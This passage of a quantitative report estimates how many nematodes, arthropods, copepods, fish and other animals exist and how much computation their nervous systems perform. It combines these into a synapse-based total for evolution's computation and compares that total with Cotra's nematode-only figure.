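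| Number of copepods | Carbon in each |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1 milligram |
| 10^20 | 10 micrograms |
| 10^21 | 1 microgram |

Only the largest copepods contain a milligram of carbon, so 10^18 is almost certainly too low. A microgram is typical of the small species, which are very common, but other species are much heavier. This report uses 10^20, with a range of 10^19 to 10^21. The upper end is possible because many small copepods and larvae pass through standard plankton nets.

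Ray's neuron total for copepods implies only about 10^18 animals. With the correction, copepods may collectively have roughly as many neurons as nematodes, rather than a negligible share of the total.

### Fish

Most fish are a few centimetres long and live in dim water between about 200 and 1,000 metres down. Bar-On and Milo (2019), in *The Biomass Composition of the Oceans*, describe how these fish hide at depth by day and rise at night to feed on plankton. They are hard to count because many avoid nets.

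In 1980 Jakob Gjøsaeter and Kouichi Kawaguchi used trawl surveys to estimate that these deep-water fish weigh about 1 billion tonnes in total. In 2014 Xabier Irigoien and colleagues used echo soundings from a voyage around the world and concluded that the total is at least ten times higher. But some of those echoes may not have come from fish, because siphonophores, jellyfish relatives that often carry a gas-filled float, can return a signal much like that of a fish with a swim bladder. In 2019 Roland Proud and colleagues allowed for this and other unknowns and estimated a range of 1.8 to 16 billion tonnes, which includes Irigoien's figure but does not confirm it.

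Turning mass into numbers requires an average weight. This report used Ray's 0.3 grams and Fabiano's 5.7 grams:

| Mass of deep-water fish | Number at 5.7 g each | Number at 0.3 g each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tonnes | 2 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^15 |
| 1.8 billion tonnes | 3 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^15 |
| 16 billion tonnes | 3 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^16 |

The number of fish is therefore uncertain by more than a factor of 100. Their total brain tissue is less uncertain, because for a given total mass of fish, a larger number of fish means that each has a smaller brain on average.

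### How the older compilations hold up

The most widely used table of animal numbers is in the supplement to *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), with every figure rounded to the nearest power of ten.

| Group | Reducing Suffering | Bar-On and colleagues | Range in this report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 10^20 to 10^22 | 10^21 | 5 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^21 |
| Land arthropods | 10^17 to 10^19 | 10^18 | 5 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^19 |
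| Copepods | about 10^18 | 10^20 (all marine arthropods) | 10^19 to 10^21 |
| Fish | 10^13 to 10^15 or more | 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^16 |

Tomasik found the match between his numbers and the 2018 table comforting, but noted that they share some sources. For land arthropods, both rely on C. B. Williams, who in 1960 extrapolated from soil at a single English research station. Williams calculated 8 × 10^18 "insects", suspected that cold regions made this too high, and settled on 10^18 as a working hypothesis, although his original figure was closer to the modern count.

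Some groups have no proper survey. Tomasik suggests there are about 10^19 gastrotrichs, which are microscopic worm-like animals, by assuming 50,000 per square metre across the entire ocean floor. The uncertainty may be wider than the published ranges even for surveyed groups. *The sizes of life*, which adds up the mass of all living things by body size, gives 95% confidence bounds two orders of magnitude wide for organisms of up to about 10 grams.

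### Estimating a population from body size

No survey can reach the deep past, and soft-bodied worms leave hardly any fossils. For large animals, palaeontologists can use the tendency of bigger species to live at lower densities. Across living species,

population density ∝ (body mass)^(−3/4)

a pattern called Damuth's law after the ecologist John Damuth. In 2021 Charles Marshall and colleagues used it to estimate how many *Tyrannosaurus rex* had lived, leaving out young juveniles:

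1. An adult weighed about 5.2 tonnes. For a predator of that weight, with a metabolism between those of a mammal and a large lizard, the law gives about one animal per 110 square kilometres.
2. The species' range covered about 2.3 million square kilometres, so about 20,000 were alive at once.
3. The species lasted about 127,000 generations, which makes 2.5 billion animals in all.

The 95% range for the number alive at once is 1,300 to 328,000. Most of that spread comes from the law, because living species of the same weight differ so much in population density. Gaps in the fossil evidence add little to it.

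A cruder calculation, made for this report, extends the law from small animals to tyrannosaurs. Tomasik quotes a typical density of 1,000 per square kilometre for animals weighing 10 grams. A tyrannosaur weighed 520,000 times as much, and 520,000^(3/4) is about 19,000, so its expected density is 0.05 per square kilometre. That gives about 120,000 tyrannosaurs alive at once, six times Marshall and colleagues' central figure but within their range. Much of the difference arises because predators are scarcer than plant-eaters of the same size.

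The method works badly for nematodes. It gives the density of one species, so a total for the whole group also requires the number of species living in each place, and fossils don't provide that for worms.

Damuth's law also suggests a way to estimate past numbers from food supply. Population density falls with body mass about as fast as each animal's energy use rises, which is roughly as mass^(3/4), so a species of mouse and a species of elephant use similar amounts of food per square kilometre. If food limits small animals too, their past numbers should have followed the growth of plants and algae.

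### Food supply before forests

The ocean accounts for about half of the world's primary production (the making of organic matter from carbon dioxide), according to Bar-On and Milo. If the ancient ocean was as productive as today's, the world's food supply before land plants was about half of what it is now. Halving the food supply would by itself change the tally little. But by the counts above, nearly 90% of nematodes and almost all mites and springtails live in soil.

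Van den Hoogen and colleagues found in their survey that the number of nematodes depends far more on soil properties, especially the amount of organic carbon, than on climate. For example, nematodes are abundant in tropical peatlands but relatively scarce in most other tropical soils. Organic carbon in soil comes mainly from plants, so bare Precambrian land can't have supported anything like today's nematode population.

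Plants reached land by about 470 million years ago, but forests did not appear until about 390 million years ago. Bar-On and colleagues cite an estimate that between 500 and 400 million years ago, mosses, lichens, algae and similar cover on land held about 5 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 1% of the 450 billion tonnes in all plants today. The difference in food was smaller, since most of a forest is wood, which few animals eat. Modern leaves contain only about 15 billion tonnes of carbon, and the early cover held a third of that. Soil animals before the forests may have been anywhere from 1% to a third as numerous as they are now, depending on which ratio better represents the food supply.

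Fossils suggest that a recognisable soil community existed soon afterwards. The Rhynie chert in Scotland, about 407 million years old, preserves some of the oldest known nematodes, mites and springtails. This report therefore assumes that soil animals reached roughly modern numbers 400 million years ago.

### Whether numbers stayed constant after that

Cotra's assumption of a steady population is probably off by no more than a factor of two or three over the last 400 million years.

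Tundra and boreal forest hold 39% of all soil nematodes today, but for long warm periods the world had little or no tundra. Even if every nematode in those regions disappeared and no others replaced them, the soil total would fall by less than half. About 300 million years ago, coal swamps with carbon-rich soils covered large areas, so there may have been more nematodes then than now.

Mass extinctions also make little difference. Even if each of the five largest had wiped out all small animals for 10 million years, which is far worse than what happened, the loss would be 50 million years, or an eighth of the period.

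The assumption does fail for soil animals before about 400 million years ago. A convenient way to allow for this is an effective duration, the time that a group would have needed at its present population to reach the same total:

effective duration = (sum of the population over all years) / (present population)

A group that was absent for 200 million years and then stayed at its present population for 400 million has an effective duration of 400 million years. Multiplying its present population by the full 600 million years would overstate its contribution by half. If its numbers instead rose steadily from zero to that level over the first 200 million years, those years would count as 100 million and the effective duration would be 500 million.

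For nematodes, this report calculates:

1. Soil: 8 × 10^20 worms for 400 million years is 3.2 × 10^29 worm-years.
2. Sea floor: 10^20 worms for 540 million years is 5.4 × 10^28 worm-years.
3. The sum is 3.7 × 10^29 worm-years. Dividing it by 9 × 10^20 worms gives an effective duration of about 415 million years.

That is 69% of Cotra's 600 million years. Her rounding to 10^16 seconds happened to shorten the period even more, to 317 million years.

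The start dates for the other groups are harder to choose. Insects may have been scarce before they could fly, so this report counts them at full numbers only from about 320 million years ago. The oldest definite copepod fossils are about 300 million years old, although some Cambrian fragments from about 500 million years ago look like copepod mouthparts. The first fish lived about 520 million years ago, but the families that dominate deep water today appeared only within roughly the last 100 million years.

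If a group evolved late, other animals may have eaten the same food before it appeared. Other small crustaceans could have filled the copepods' place in the plankton, and other swimmers could have filled that of deep-water fish. Using only the modern group's history would then leave out the nervous systems of the animals it replaced, so the last column below gives a range for copepods and fish.

The central figures and the dates of full numbers are this report's judgements from the evidence above.

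| Group | Alive at once today | Range | First appeared (million years ago) | Near full numbers since (million years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil nematodes | 8 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^20 to 2 × 10^21 | at least 407 | 400 |
| Marine nematodes | 10^20 | 6 × 10^19 to 10^21 | about 540 | 540 |
| Copepods | 10^20 | 10^19 to 10^21 | 300 to 500 | 300 to 500 |
| Soil mites and springtails | 10^19 | 5 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^19 | at least 407 | 400 |
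| Insects and other land arthropods | 3 × 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 | about 470 (insects) | 320 |
| Fish | 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^16 | about 520 | 100 to 360 |

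## How much computation a small nervous system performs

Cotra's count of nematodes has held up well, so her total now depends mainly on her estimate of 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. That estimate is based on a count of the worm's synapses, and the same method works for any animal whose synapses have been counted or can be estimated, including the insects and fish she left out.

### The synapse method

As in the estimate for the human brain, the method multiplies three numbers:

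FLOP/s = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

A signal is usually one spike arriving at one synapse. The method counts signals at synapses because far more happens there than in the neurons' cell bodies. If every neuron in a brain fires once a second, a neuron with 1,000 incoming synapses receives 1,000 signals for each spike it sends. The third number is 1 in the simplest model and higher in models that also track, for example, how a synapse weakens with repeated use.

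*C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses. If each synapse carries one signal per second and each signal takes one FLOP, the nervous system performs about 7,500 FLOP/s, which rounds to Cotra's figure of 10^4.

The synapse count is the most certain of the three inputs. The first map of the worm's nervous system, which John White and colleagues published in 1986, contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions (channels that let current flow directly between cells). These add up to 7,600, so the usual figure of 7,500 seems to include all three. Counting only the chemical synapses would lower the estimate by a third. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, up to 40–50% of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex. These uncertainties are small compared with the uncertainty about the second input.

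### Signals without spikes

Only a few of the worm's neurons are thought to fire spikes. Its motor neurons reportedly lack the voltage-gated sodium channels that produce the spike in the Hodgkin–Huxley model. They use graded signals instead: their voltage varies smoothly, and their synapses release more or less transmitter as it changes.

A graded signal is continuous, so there is nothing to count. A computer model has to sample it at intervals, and the modeller decides how often. With 7,500 synapses and one FLOP per update, this report calculates:

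| Updates of each synapse | FLOP/s for the worm |
|---|---|
| One every 0.75 seconds | 10^4 |
| 10 per second | 7.5 × 10^4 |
| 1,000 per second | 7.5 × 10^6 |

The first row is Cotra's figure. Following a wave takes at least two samples per cycle, so updates every 0.75 seconds can capture only voltage changes that take at least 1.5 seconds to rise and fall.

Time steps of more than half a second may be enough to model much of what a worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe artificial neural networks, trained on recordings from 284 worms, that advance in steps of about 0.7 seconds and predict the activity of the worm's neurons up to about 20 seconds ahead. But the recordings track calcium, which changes more slowly than voltage, and one of the largest sets captured only 1.7 images per second. A model trained on such data can't show whether faster signals matter.

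The method also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the neurons themselves. This is reasonable for a human neuron, which has thousands of synapses, but less so for a worm neuron, which has only about 25. Simulating all 302 neurons with the leaky integrate-and-fire model, at 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP/s each, takes 10^6 to 10^7 FLOP/s. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons would take about 4 × 10^8. Cotra's figure is therefore near the bottom of the plausible range, and representing the worm's voltages in any detail would take hundreds or thousands of times more computation.

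### A fruit fly from its connectome

The adult fruit fly is the largest animal with a nearly complete map of its brain. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues reconstructed 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them from electron microscope images of one female (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, 2024). Correcting the software's tracing errors took about 33 person-years.

The figure of 50 million synapses often cited for this map is too low for estimating computation. Software detected about 130 million synapses in the whole brain, but the map includes a synapse only if both of its ends belong to traced neurons. Fewer than half of the receiving ends do, because most are on fine twigs that nobody has reattached to a neuron. The omitted synapses still carry signals in the fly. The software also misses synapses more often than it reports false ones, so even 130 million may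 be too low.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a synapse. In flies, a single release site usually faces several receiving neurons, and Dorkenwald and colleagues count each pairing separately. This suits the synapse method because a model has to update every receiving neuron. Shared release sites are also common in *C. elegans*, so counting the worm's release sites instead would underestimate its synapses relative to the fly's.

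The fly's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate from the oxygen consumption of a resting fly brain that it produces about 5 × 10^12 molecules of ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel, per second. One spike uses roughly 9 million of these molecules, judging by a blowfly neuron. If all the ATP went to spikes, the brain's 140,000 neurons could average at most four spikes per second each. The true average must be lower because synapses and resting neurons also need energy.

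If each synapse handles one to four signals per second and each signal takes one FLOP, 130 million synapses perform 1.3 × 10^8 to 5 × 10^8 FLOP/s. Including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, would add about 45 million synapses and raise the estimate by about a third.

We checked the result against the human brain. The oxygen figure implies that a fly brain runs on about 1.2 millionths of a watt, and a human brain uses 20 watts, 17 million times as much. If both perform the same amount of computation per joule, and the human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the fly brain performs 6 × 10^7 FLOP/s. That is within a factor of ten of the synapse estimate, which is good agreement for such different methods.

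*The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) gave a higher estimate of 10^9 FLOP/s. It assumed 1,000 synapses per neuron, which was a good guess, and 10 spikes per second, which is more than the fly's energy supply can sustain. For a model with realistic neurons, the paper raises the estimate to 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This is 1.2 million times higher, and 1.2 million is also the number of FLOP/s needed to simulate one Hodgkin–Huxley neuron. If the factor came from there, the calculation is mistaken, because it multiplies the FLOP/s per neuron by the number of synaptic signals per second instead of by the number of neurons. Multiplying by 10^5 neurons gives 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times less.

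### Springtails, fish and mice

No one has mapped the nervous system of a springtail or a mite, and Tomasik's figure of 5,800 neurons for a springtail is only inferred from its body size. The best stand-in is a newly hatched fruit fly larva, whose mapped brain has 3,000 neurons and 500,000 synapses, or about 170 synapses per neuron. At the same ratio, a springtail would have about a million synapses, which at one signal per synapse per second gives 10^6 FLOP/s. Both numbers in this estimate are guesses, and their product could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

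For fish, the number of neurons is better known than the number of synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues give about 100,000 neurons for a zebrafish larva and 10 million for an adult, twice as many as Ray assumed. They left zebrafish out of their computing estimates because they found no reliable synapse count. A partial map of the larva's brainstem has about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses. That is 25 synapses per neuron, the same as in the worm, but the ratio is misleadingly low because neurons in such a small sample receive many of their inputs from outside it.

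This report assumes 1,000 synapses per fish neuron, slightly more than in the fly and fewer than in the mouse. An adult zebrafish then has about 10^10 synapses. Firing rates in zebrafish larvae range from about nine spikes per second in some sensory neurons to almost none in some neurons that control balance, so one spike per second is a reasonable average. That gives 10^10 FLOP/s.

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. In the largest mapped piece, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, software found 523 million synapses among roughly 120,000 neurons, or 4,400 per neuron. That ratio doesn't hold for the whole brain, because 52 million of the neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are tiny cells with only a few inputs. The other 18 million would have about 8 × 10^10 synapses at the cortical ratio, and rounding up to 10^11 allows for the cerebellum. Researchers modelling energy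 use in rodent cortex assume an average of four spikes per second per neuron, so the mouse brain performs between 10^11 and 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s by the synapse method.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate far more for the same animal, about 10^14 FLOP/s. They assume 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, and the upper figure is close to the computation needed to simulate a neuron with five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments. Both estimates are for the same 70 million neurons, so the 250- to 1,000-fold difference comes from how much detail each model includes.

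### The human range

The human estimate has received the most scrutiny. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s comes from one of these, which is based mainly on the synapse method.

A second approach takes a part of the brain that artificial systems can imitate, such as the retina or visual cortex, and scales up the FLOP/s those systems use to estimate a figure for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this approach less weight, partly because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does. Some recent models of retinal neurons imply higher totals, but he considers them very weak evidence.

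Landauer's principle also sets a physical limit, which this report calculates to be about 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second for a brain at body temperature running on 20 watts. Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching human performance takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He briefly mentions a fourth method, based on how much information moves around the brain, but did not check the resulting estimates.

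He is not a neuroscientist, and he warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic than average to low figures. The estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is still the best available starting point for the smaller animals, because it is based on a stated standard, doing tasks as well as the brain does.

### What working simulations reproduce and what they cost

The estimates can be compared with simulations of all or part of several nervous systems. Zanichelli and colleagues review dozens of these simulations, and the table covers some of the most informative.

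| Simulation | Size | What it reproduces | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm, a model of *C. elegans* (2024) | 136 neurons, each divided into many compartments | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical; correlations in neural activity | More than half of the neurons; other behaviours |
| Whole fruit fly brain (2024) | 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons | Responses in the circuits for feeding and grooming | Spontaneous activity; electrical synapses; a body |
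| Fruit fly visual system (2024) | 45,000 neurons without spikes | Detection of motion and its direction | The rest of the brain |
| simZFish, a zebrafish larva (2024) | Units that stand for groups of neurons | Holding position in flowing water by sight | Single neurons; other behaviours |
| Mouse visual cortex (2020) | 52,000 detailed and 179,000 simple neurons | Average firing rates; preferences for direction | The rest of the brain; its pattern of electrical currents did not match at first |
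| Human cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion integrate-and-fire neurons | An eye reflex | A measured wiring diagram |
| Whole human brain (2024) | 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons | Signals in brain scans | A measured wiring diagram; single-neuron data |

The fly model is the most impressive of these, considering how simple it is. Philip Shiu and colleagues took the wiring from the connectome, gave every neuron the same basic equations and adjusted only the strength of a synapse. They chose a value at which stimulating the fly's sugar sensors at 100 spikes per second made a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Experiments on real flies matched 91% of the model's 164 predictions. (Shiu is also a co-author of the 2025 review.) But the predictions were mostly about two well-studied circuits, and the model's neurons are silent until stimulated. No whole-brain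 fly model yet has all its neurons active at their natural resting rates. Other teams have built simulated fly bodies that walk and fly convincingly, but these are mostly controlled by artificial networks trained for the purpose.

Even a small nervous system can be hard to simulate, as work on the nematode worm has shown. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes more than 25 years of failed attempts. OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe sends no information from the body back to the neurons. BAAIWorm does send this feedback. Its developers checked five of its neurons against electrical recordings, then tuned the synapses until the whole network's activity looked right, so the synapses may not match those of a real worm.

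Modellers have enough computing power for these models but lack the data they need, such as the strength of each synapse and the properties of each neuron's ion channels. BAAIWorm divides its neurons into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, so a branch of 200 micrometres needs at least 100. If each neuron has 100 compartments and each compartment takes as much computation as a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, simulating the 136 neurons takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s by this report's calculation. That is two million times Cotra's figure for the whole worm, but an ordinary graphics card can handle it.

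The cost also depends on how the program works. A time-based simulation updates every neuron and synapse at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. An event-driven one updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. For the fly brain's 130 million synapses, at one FLOP per update:

- Time-based: 1.3 × 10^8 synapses × 10,000 updates per second = 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s.
- Event-driven, at one spike per second: 1.3 × 10^8 × 1 = 1.3 × 10^8 FLOP/s.

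The two programs can produce the same spikes, but one performs 10,000 times as many operations on the synapses. An estimate of evolution's computation should use the lower count, because the extra operations only check synapses at times when nothing has happened there.

Large simulations waste even more. The cerebellum model took 578 seconds to simulate one second on Japan's K computer, which at its full speed of 1.13 × 10^16 FLOP/s could have performed 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP in that time. The model has 5.4 trillion synapses, so even at ten signals per second each, the synapse method gives only 5 × 10^13 FLOP, about 100,000 times less. Updating 68 billion integrate-and-fire neurons at fixed intervals adds at most 3 × 10^15 FLOP. Much of the remaining capacity probably went unused, because processors in brain simulations spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or other processors. The whole-brain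 model had the same problem on a larger scale. It needed 14,012 GPUs and still ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain.

None of these simulations shows how much computation is enough. The ones that use more computation are no more lifelike than the ones that use less, which leave out much of what the animal does. The human model matched activity across the cortex with a correlation of 0.75, but only after its developers tuned it to brain scans. Zanichelli and colleagues base their hardware estimates on two scenarios, and even the more detailed one leaves out long-term changes in synapses, so an animal simulated that way could not form lasting memories.

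### Counting synapses instead of neurons

Nematodes, small land arthropods and fish have similar numbers of neurons in Ray's tally, which makes them look equally important. They look very different if synapses do most of the computation:

| Nervous system | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | 7,500 | 25 |
| Fruit fly larva, newly hatched | 3,000 | 5 × 10^5 | 170 |
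| Adult fruit fly, traced synapses only | 139,255 | 5.45 × 10^7 | 390 |
| Adult fruit fly, all detected synapses | 139,255 | 1.3 × 10^8 | 930 |
| Mouse brain (this report's estimate) | 7 × 10^7 | 10^11 | 1,400 |
| Human brain | 8.6 × 10^10 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 1,200 to 12,000 |

A fruit fly has as many neurons as 460 nematodes but as many synapses as 17,000. If a group of flies and a group of nematodes had the same total number of neurons, the flies would have nearly 40 times as many synapses. Counting synapses instead of neurons can therefore change which group ranks first.

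Most of the increase in synapses per neuron happens between the worm and the fly. From the fly to the human brain, the number of neurons grows about 600,000-fold and the number of synapses about 2 million-fold (taking 3 × 10^14 for the human), so the ratio rises less than fourfold. It may not rise steadily among mammals. Human cortex has about 10,000 synapses per neuron, based on an estimate of 164 trillion synapses for the whole neocortex, compared with 4,400 in the mouse sample. But researchers who directly compared small pieces of cortex found that macaque neurons receive two to five times fewer inputs than mouse neurons.

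Counting synapses instead of neurons therefore mainly reduces the nematodes' share.

### Low, middle and high estimates per animal

To hold every animal to one standard, this report scales Carlsmith's human range down to the others.

The middle estimate divides his 10^15 FLOP/s by 3 × 10^14 synapses, giving about 3 FLOP/s per synapse. The low estimate divides 10^13 FLOP/s by the same number of synapses, giving 0.03 FLOP/s per synapse. For the worm, that would mean updating each synapse once every 33 seconds, which is too slow for an animal that steers as it crawls. Spiking neurons can stay silent for that long and require no computation, but graded signals never stop. The worm's low estimate therefore assumes one update per second.

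The high estimate assigns each neuron 1.2 million FLOP/s, the computation needed to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model. For 86 billion human neurons this comes to 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. Because the estimate depends on the number of neurons and not synapses, it raises the worm's figure relative to the fly's. The fly performs nearly 20,000 times as much computation as the worm in the middle column, but only about 460 times as much in the high column.

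The three columns reflect different opinions about how much detail matters, so a sum across groups of animals should use only one column. The columns don't include errors in the counts, which could change the springtail's figures by a factor of five and the fish's by about three. The worm has the widest gap between the middle and high columns, at more than four orders of magnitude, compared with two for a human.

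| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Low (FLOP/s) | Middle (FLOP/s) | High (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | 7,500 | 8 × 10^3 | 2 × 10^4 | 4 × 10^8 |
| Springtail or mite | 5,800 (inferred) | 10^6 (inferred) | 3 × 10^4 | 3 × 10^6 | 7 × 10^9 |
| Fruit fly | 1.4 × 10^5 | 1.3 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^11 |
| Small fish (adult zebrafish) | 10^7 | 10^10 (assumed) | 3 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^10 | 10^13 |
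| Mouse | 7 × 10^7 | 10^11 | 3 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^13 |
| Human | 8.6 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |

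## A total by animal group, with its uncertainty

The total for each group is the population of each kind of animal in it multiplied by that kind's computation rate per animal, then summed. The calculations below are this report's own unless the text names another source.

### The remaining inputs

The zebrafish in the earlier per-animal table is too light to represent the 10^15 fish in the population table. At 0.3 grams each, 10^15 zebrafish would weigh 0.3 billion tonnes, less than a third of the lowest survey estimate. Fabiano's average fish weighs 5.7 grams, which gives a total of 5.7 billion tonnes, well within the surveyed range. The calculation therefore uses Fabiano's figure of 20 million neurons per fish, which gives 2 × 10^10 synapses per fish at 1,000 synapses per neuron.

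There is no good neuron count for copepods. Ray's estimate on Eukaryote Writes Blog takes a figure of 400 neurons for a larval copepod, from a personal communication, and scales it by body length to 728 for an adult. But Ray gives the larva's length as 55 micrometres and then calculates with 0.55 millimetres, which is ten times as long. With 55 micrometres, the same method gives an adult about 7,300 neurons. Many copepods are immature, so 2,000 is a reasonable average. At 100 synapses per neuron, which is between the worm's 25 and the fly larva's 170, the average copepod has about 2 × 10^5 synapses.

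Ray estimates that there are 10^15 krill and assumes each has about as many neurons as a honeybee, roughly a million, but suspects that crustacean brains are relatively smaller than insect brains. At the fruit fly's ratio of synapses to neurons, a million neurons would have about 10^9 synapses.

The population estimates for land vertebrates come from Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, which gives ranges of 1 to 4 × 10^11 birds, 10^11 to 10^12 mammals, and 10^11 to 10^14 each of reptiles and amphibians. The table below uses a figure near the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, with a great tit, a mouse and a small lizard representing these groups.

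The number of neurons in a nematode hardly adds to the uncertainty. Animal Ethics' *An illustrated physiology of nervous systems in invertebrates* lists 254, 279 and 302 neurons for three species.

| Group | Alive at once | Neurons each | Synapses each | Effective duration (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 9 × 10^20 | 302 | 7,500 | 415 |
| Mites and springtails | 10^19 | 5,800 | 10^6 | 400 |
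| Insects and other land arthropods | 3 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^5 | 1.3 × 10^8 | 320 |
| Copepods | 10^20 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^5 | 400 |
| Krill | 10^15 | 10^6 | 10^9 | 400 |
| Fish | 10^15 | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^10 | 230 |
| Birds | 2 × 10^11 | 2.3 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^11 | 300 |
| Mammals | 3 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^7 | 10^11 | 300 |
| Reptiles and amphibians | 6 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 300 |

The durations for copepods and fish are the midpoints of the ranges given earlier. The 300 million years for land vertebrates is Ray's assumption.

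### The total, counted two ways

The first count uses 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, and the second uses 3 FLOP/s per synapse. Both give about 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, so the two results differ only because their estimates for smaller nervous systems differ.

For fish, the synapse count works like this:

1. 10^15 fish × 2 × 10^10 synapses = 2 × 10^25 synapses.
2. 2 × 10^25 synapses × 3 FLOP/s = 6 × 10^25 FLOP/s.
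3. 230 million years is 7.3 × 10^15 seconds.
4. 6 × 10^25 FLOP/s × 7.3 × 10^15 seconds = 4.4 × 10^41 FLOP.

The same steps for every group give:

| Group | FLOP/s, by neurons | Total FLOP, by neurons | FLOP/s, by synapses | Total FLOP, by synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^43 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^41 |
| Mites and springtails | 5.8 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^42 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^41 |
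| Insects and other land arthropods | 4.2 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^42 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^42 |
| Marine crustaceans | 2.0 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^43 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^41 |
| Fish | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^42 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^41 |
| Land vertebrates | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^40 | 4.7 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^39 |
| **All groups** | 5.9 × 10^27 | 7.4 × 10^43 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^42 |

The neuron count gives a total 24 times higher, because it treats a worm neuron with 25 synapses as doing as much computation as a human neuron with thousands, so the synapse count is the better default. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, likewise calls the number of neurons an imprecise indicator of a brain's processing capacity, since firing rates and connections also matter. *Small animals have enormous brains for their size* suggests that synapse counts might be better but notes that they are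 hard to obtain. The synapse figures for mites, copepods and fish, three of those that matter most here, are guesses.

Land vertebrates add little to either count. Fabiano estimates a much larger share for amphibians, more than a quarter of the neuron-years of fish, but using that estimate would add about 4% to the synapse total. Humans add even less, about 10^35 FLOP.

### Testing the nematode shortcut

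When computation is estimated from the number of synapses, nematodes perform only 9% of the total. Insects and other larger land arthropods perform more than four times as much as nematodes, marine crustaceans three times as much, and fish 1.6 times as much. Astral Codex Ten was therefore wrong to confirm that all animals other than nematodes are a rounding error. Those animals perform half of the computation even when it is estimated from the number of neurons.

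Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP is about 30 times lower than the synapse total. The synapse total assumes slightly more computation per worm and a longer duration, which together account for a factor of 2.7. It also includes animals that Cotra's total leaves out, which account for the remaining factor of 11.5.

As a rough check, a 9% share of computation for nematodes is consistent with their biomass and with the relative brain size of small animals, while a share near 100% would be surprising. Nematodes make up only about 1% of the mass of all animals, according to Bar-On and colleagues, so their share would also be about 1% if computation were proportional to body mass. It should be somewhat higher, because small animals have relatively large brains. According to *Small animals have enormous brains for their size*, an insect's brain can be about a sixth of its body mass, a higher proportion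 than in any vertebrate.

The result does not depend on any one group:

- If the average insect has a tenth of a fruit fly's synapses, the total falls to 2.0 × 10^42 FLOP.
- If copepods have 7,300 neurons each and 170 synapses per neuron, the total rises to 7 × 10^42.
- If there are 5 × 10^16 fish, each the size of a zebrafish, the total rises to 1.4 × 10^43, and fish perform most of the computation.

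The first of these changes still leaves the total more than seven times the nematode figure, and the other two widen the gap.

Some omitted groups could raise the total substantially. The table that Reducing Suffering reproduces lists about 10^18 annelids (earthworms and their relatives) and 10^18 molluscs. Together they would add about 2% to the present computation rate if each had as many synapses as a springtail, but would more than triple it if each had as many as a fruit fly. Most of these animals must be small, so 2% is probably closer, but nobody knows their average number of synapses.

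The strongest case for counting only nematodes comes from their graded signals, which a model has to sample at intervals. The synapse total includes about three operations per second at each worm synapse. If an adequate model has to update each synapse 10 times a second, at one FLOP per update, nematodes perform 24% of all computation. At 1,000 updates a second, they perform 97%, and the total rises to 9 × 10^43 FLOP. Whether counting only nematodes is good enough therefore depends more on the speed of the signals a worm actually uses than on the census.

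The table below applies the low and high standards from the per-animal table to all groups as well.

| Standard | FLOP/s, all animals | Total FLOP | Nematodes' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 0.03 FLOP/s per synapse, with worm synapses updated once a second | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^41 | 77% |
| Middle: 3 FLOP/s per synapse | 2.9 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^42 | 9% |
| 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron | 5.9 × 10^27 | 7.4 × 10^43 | 48% |
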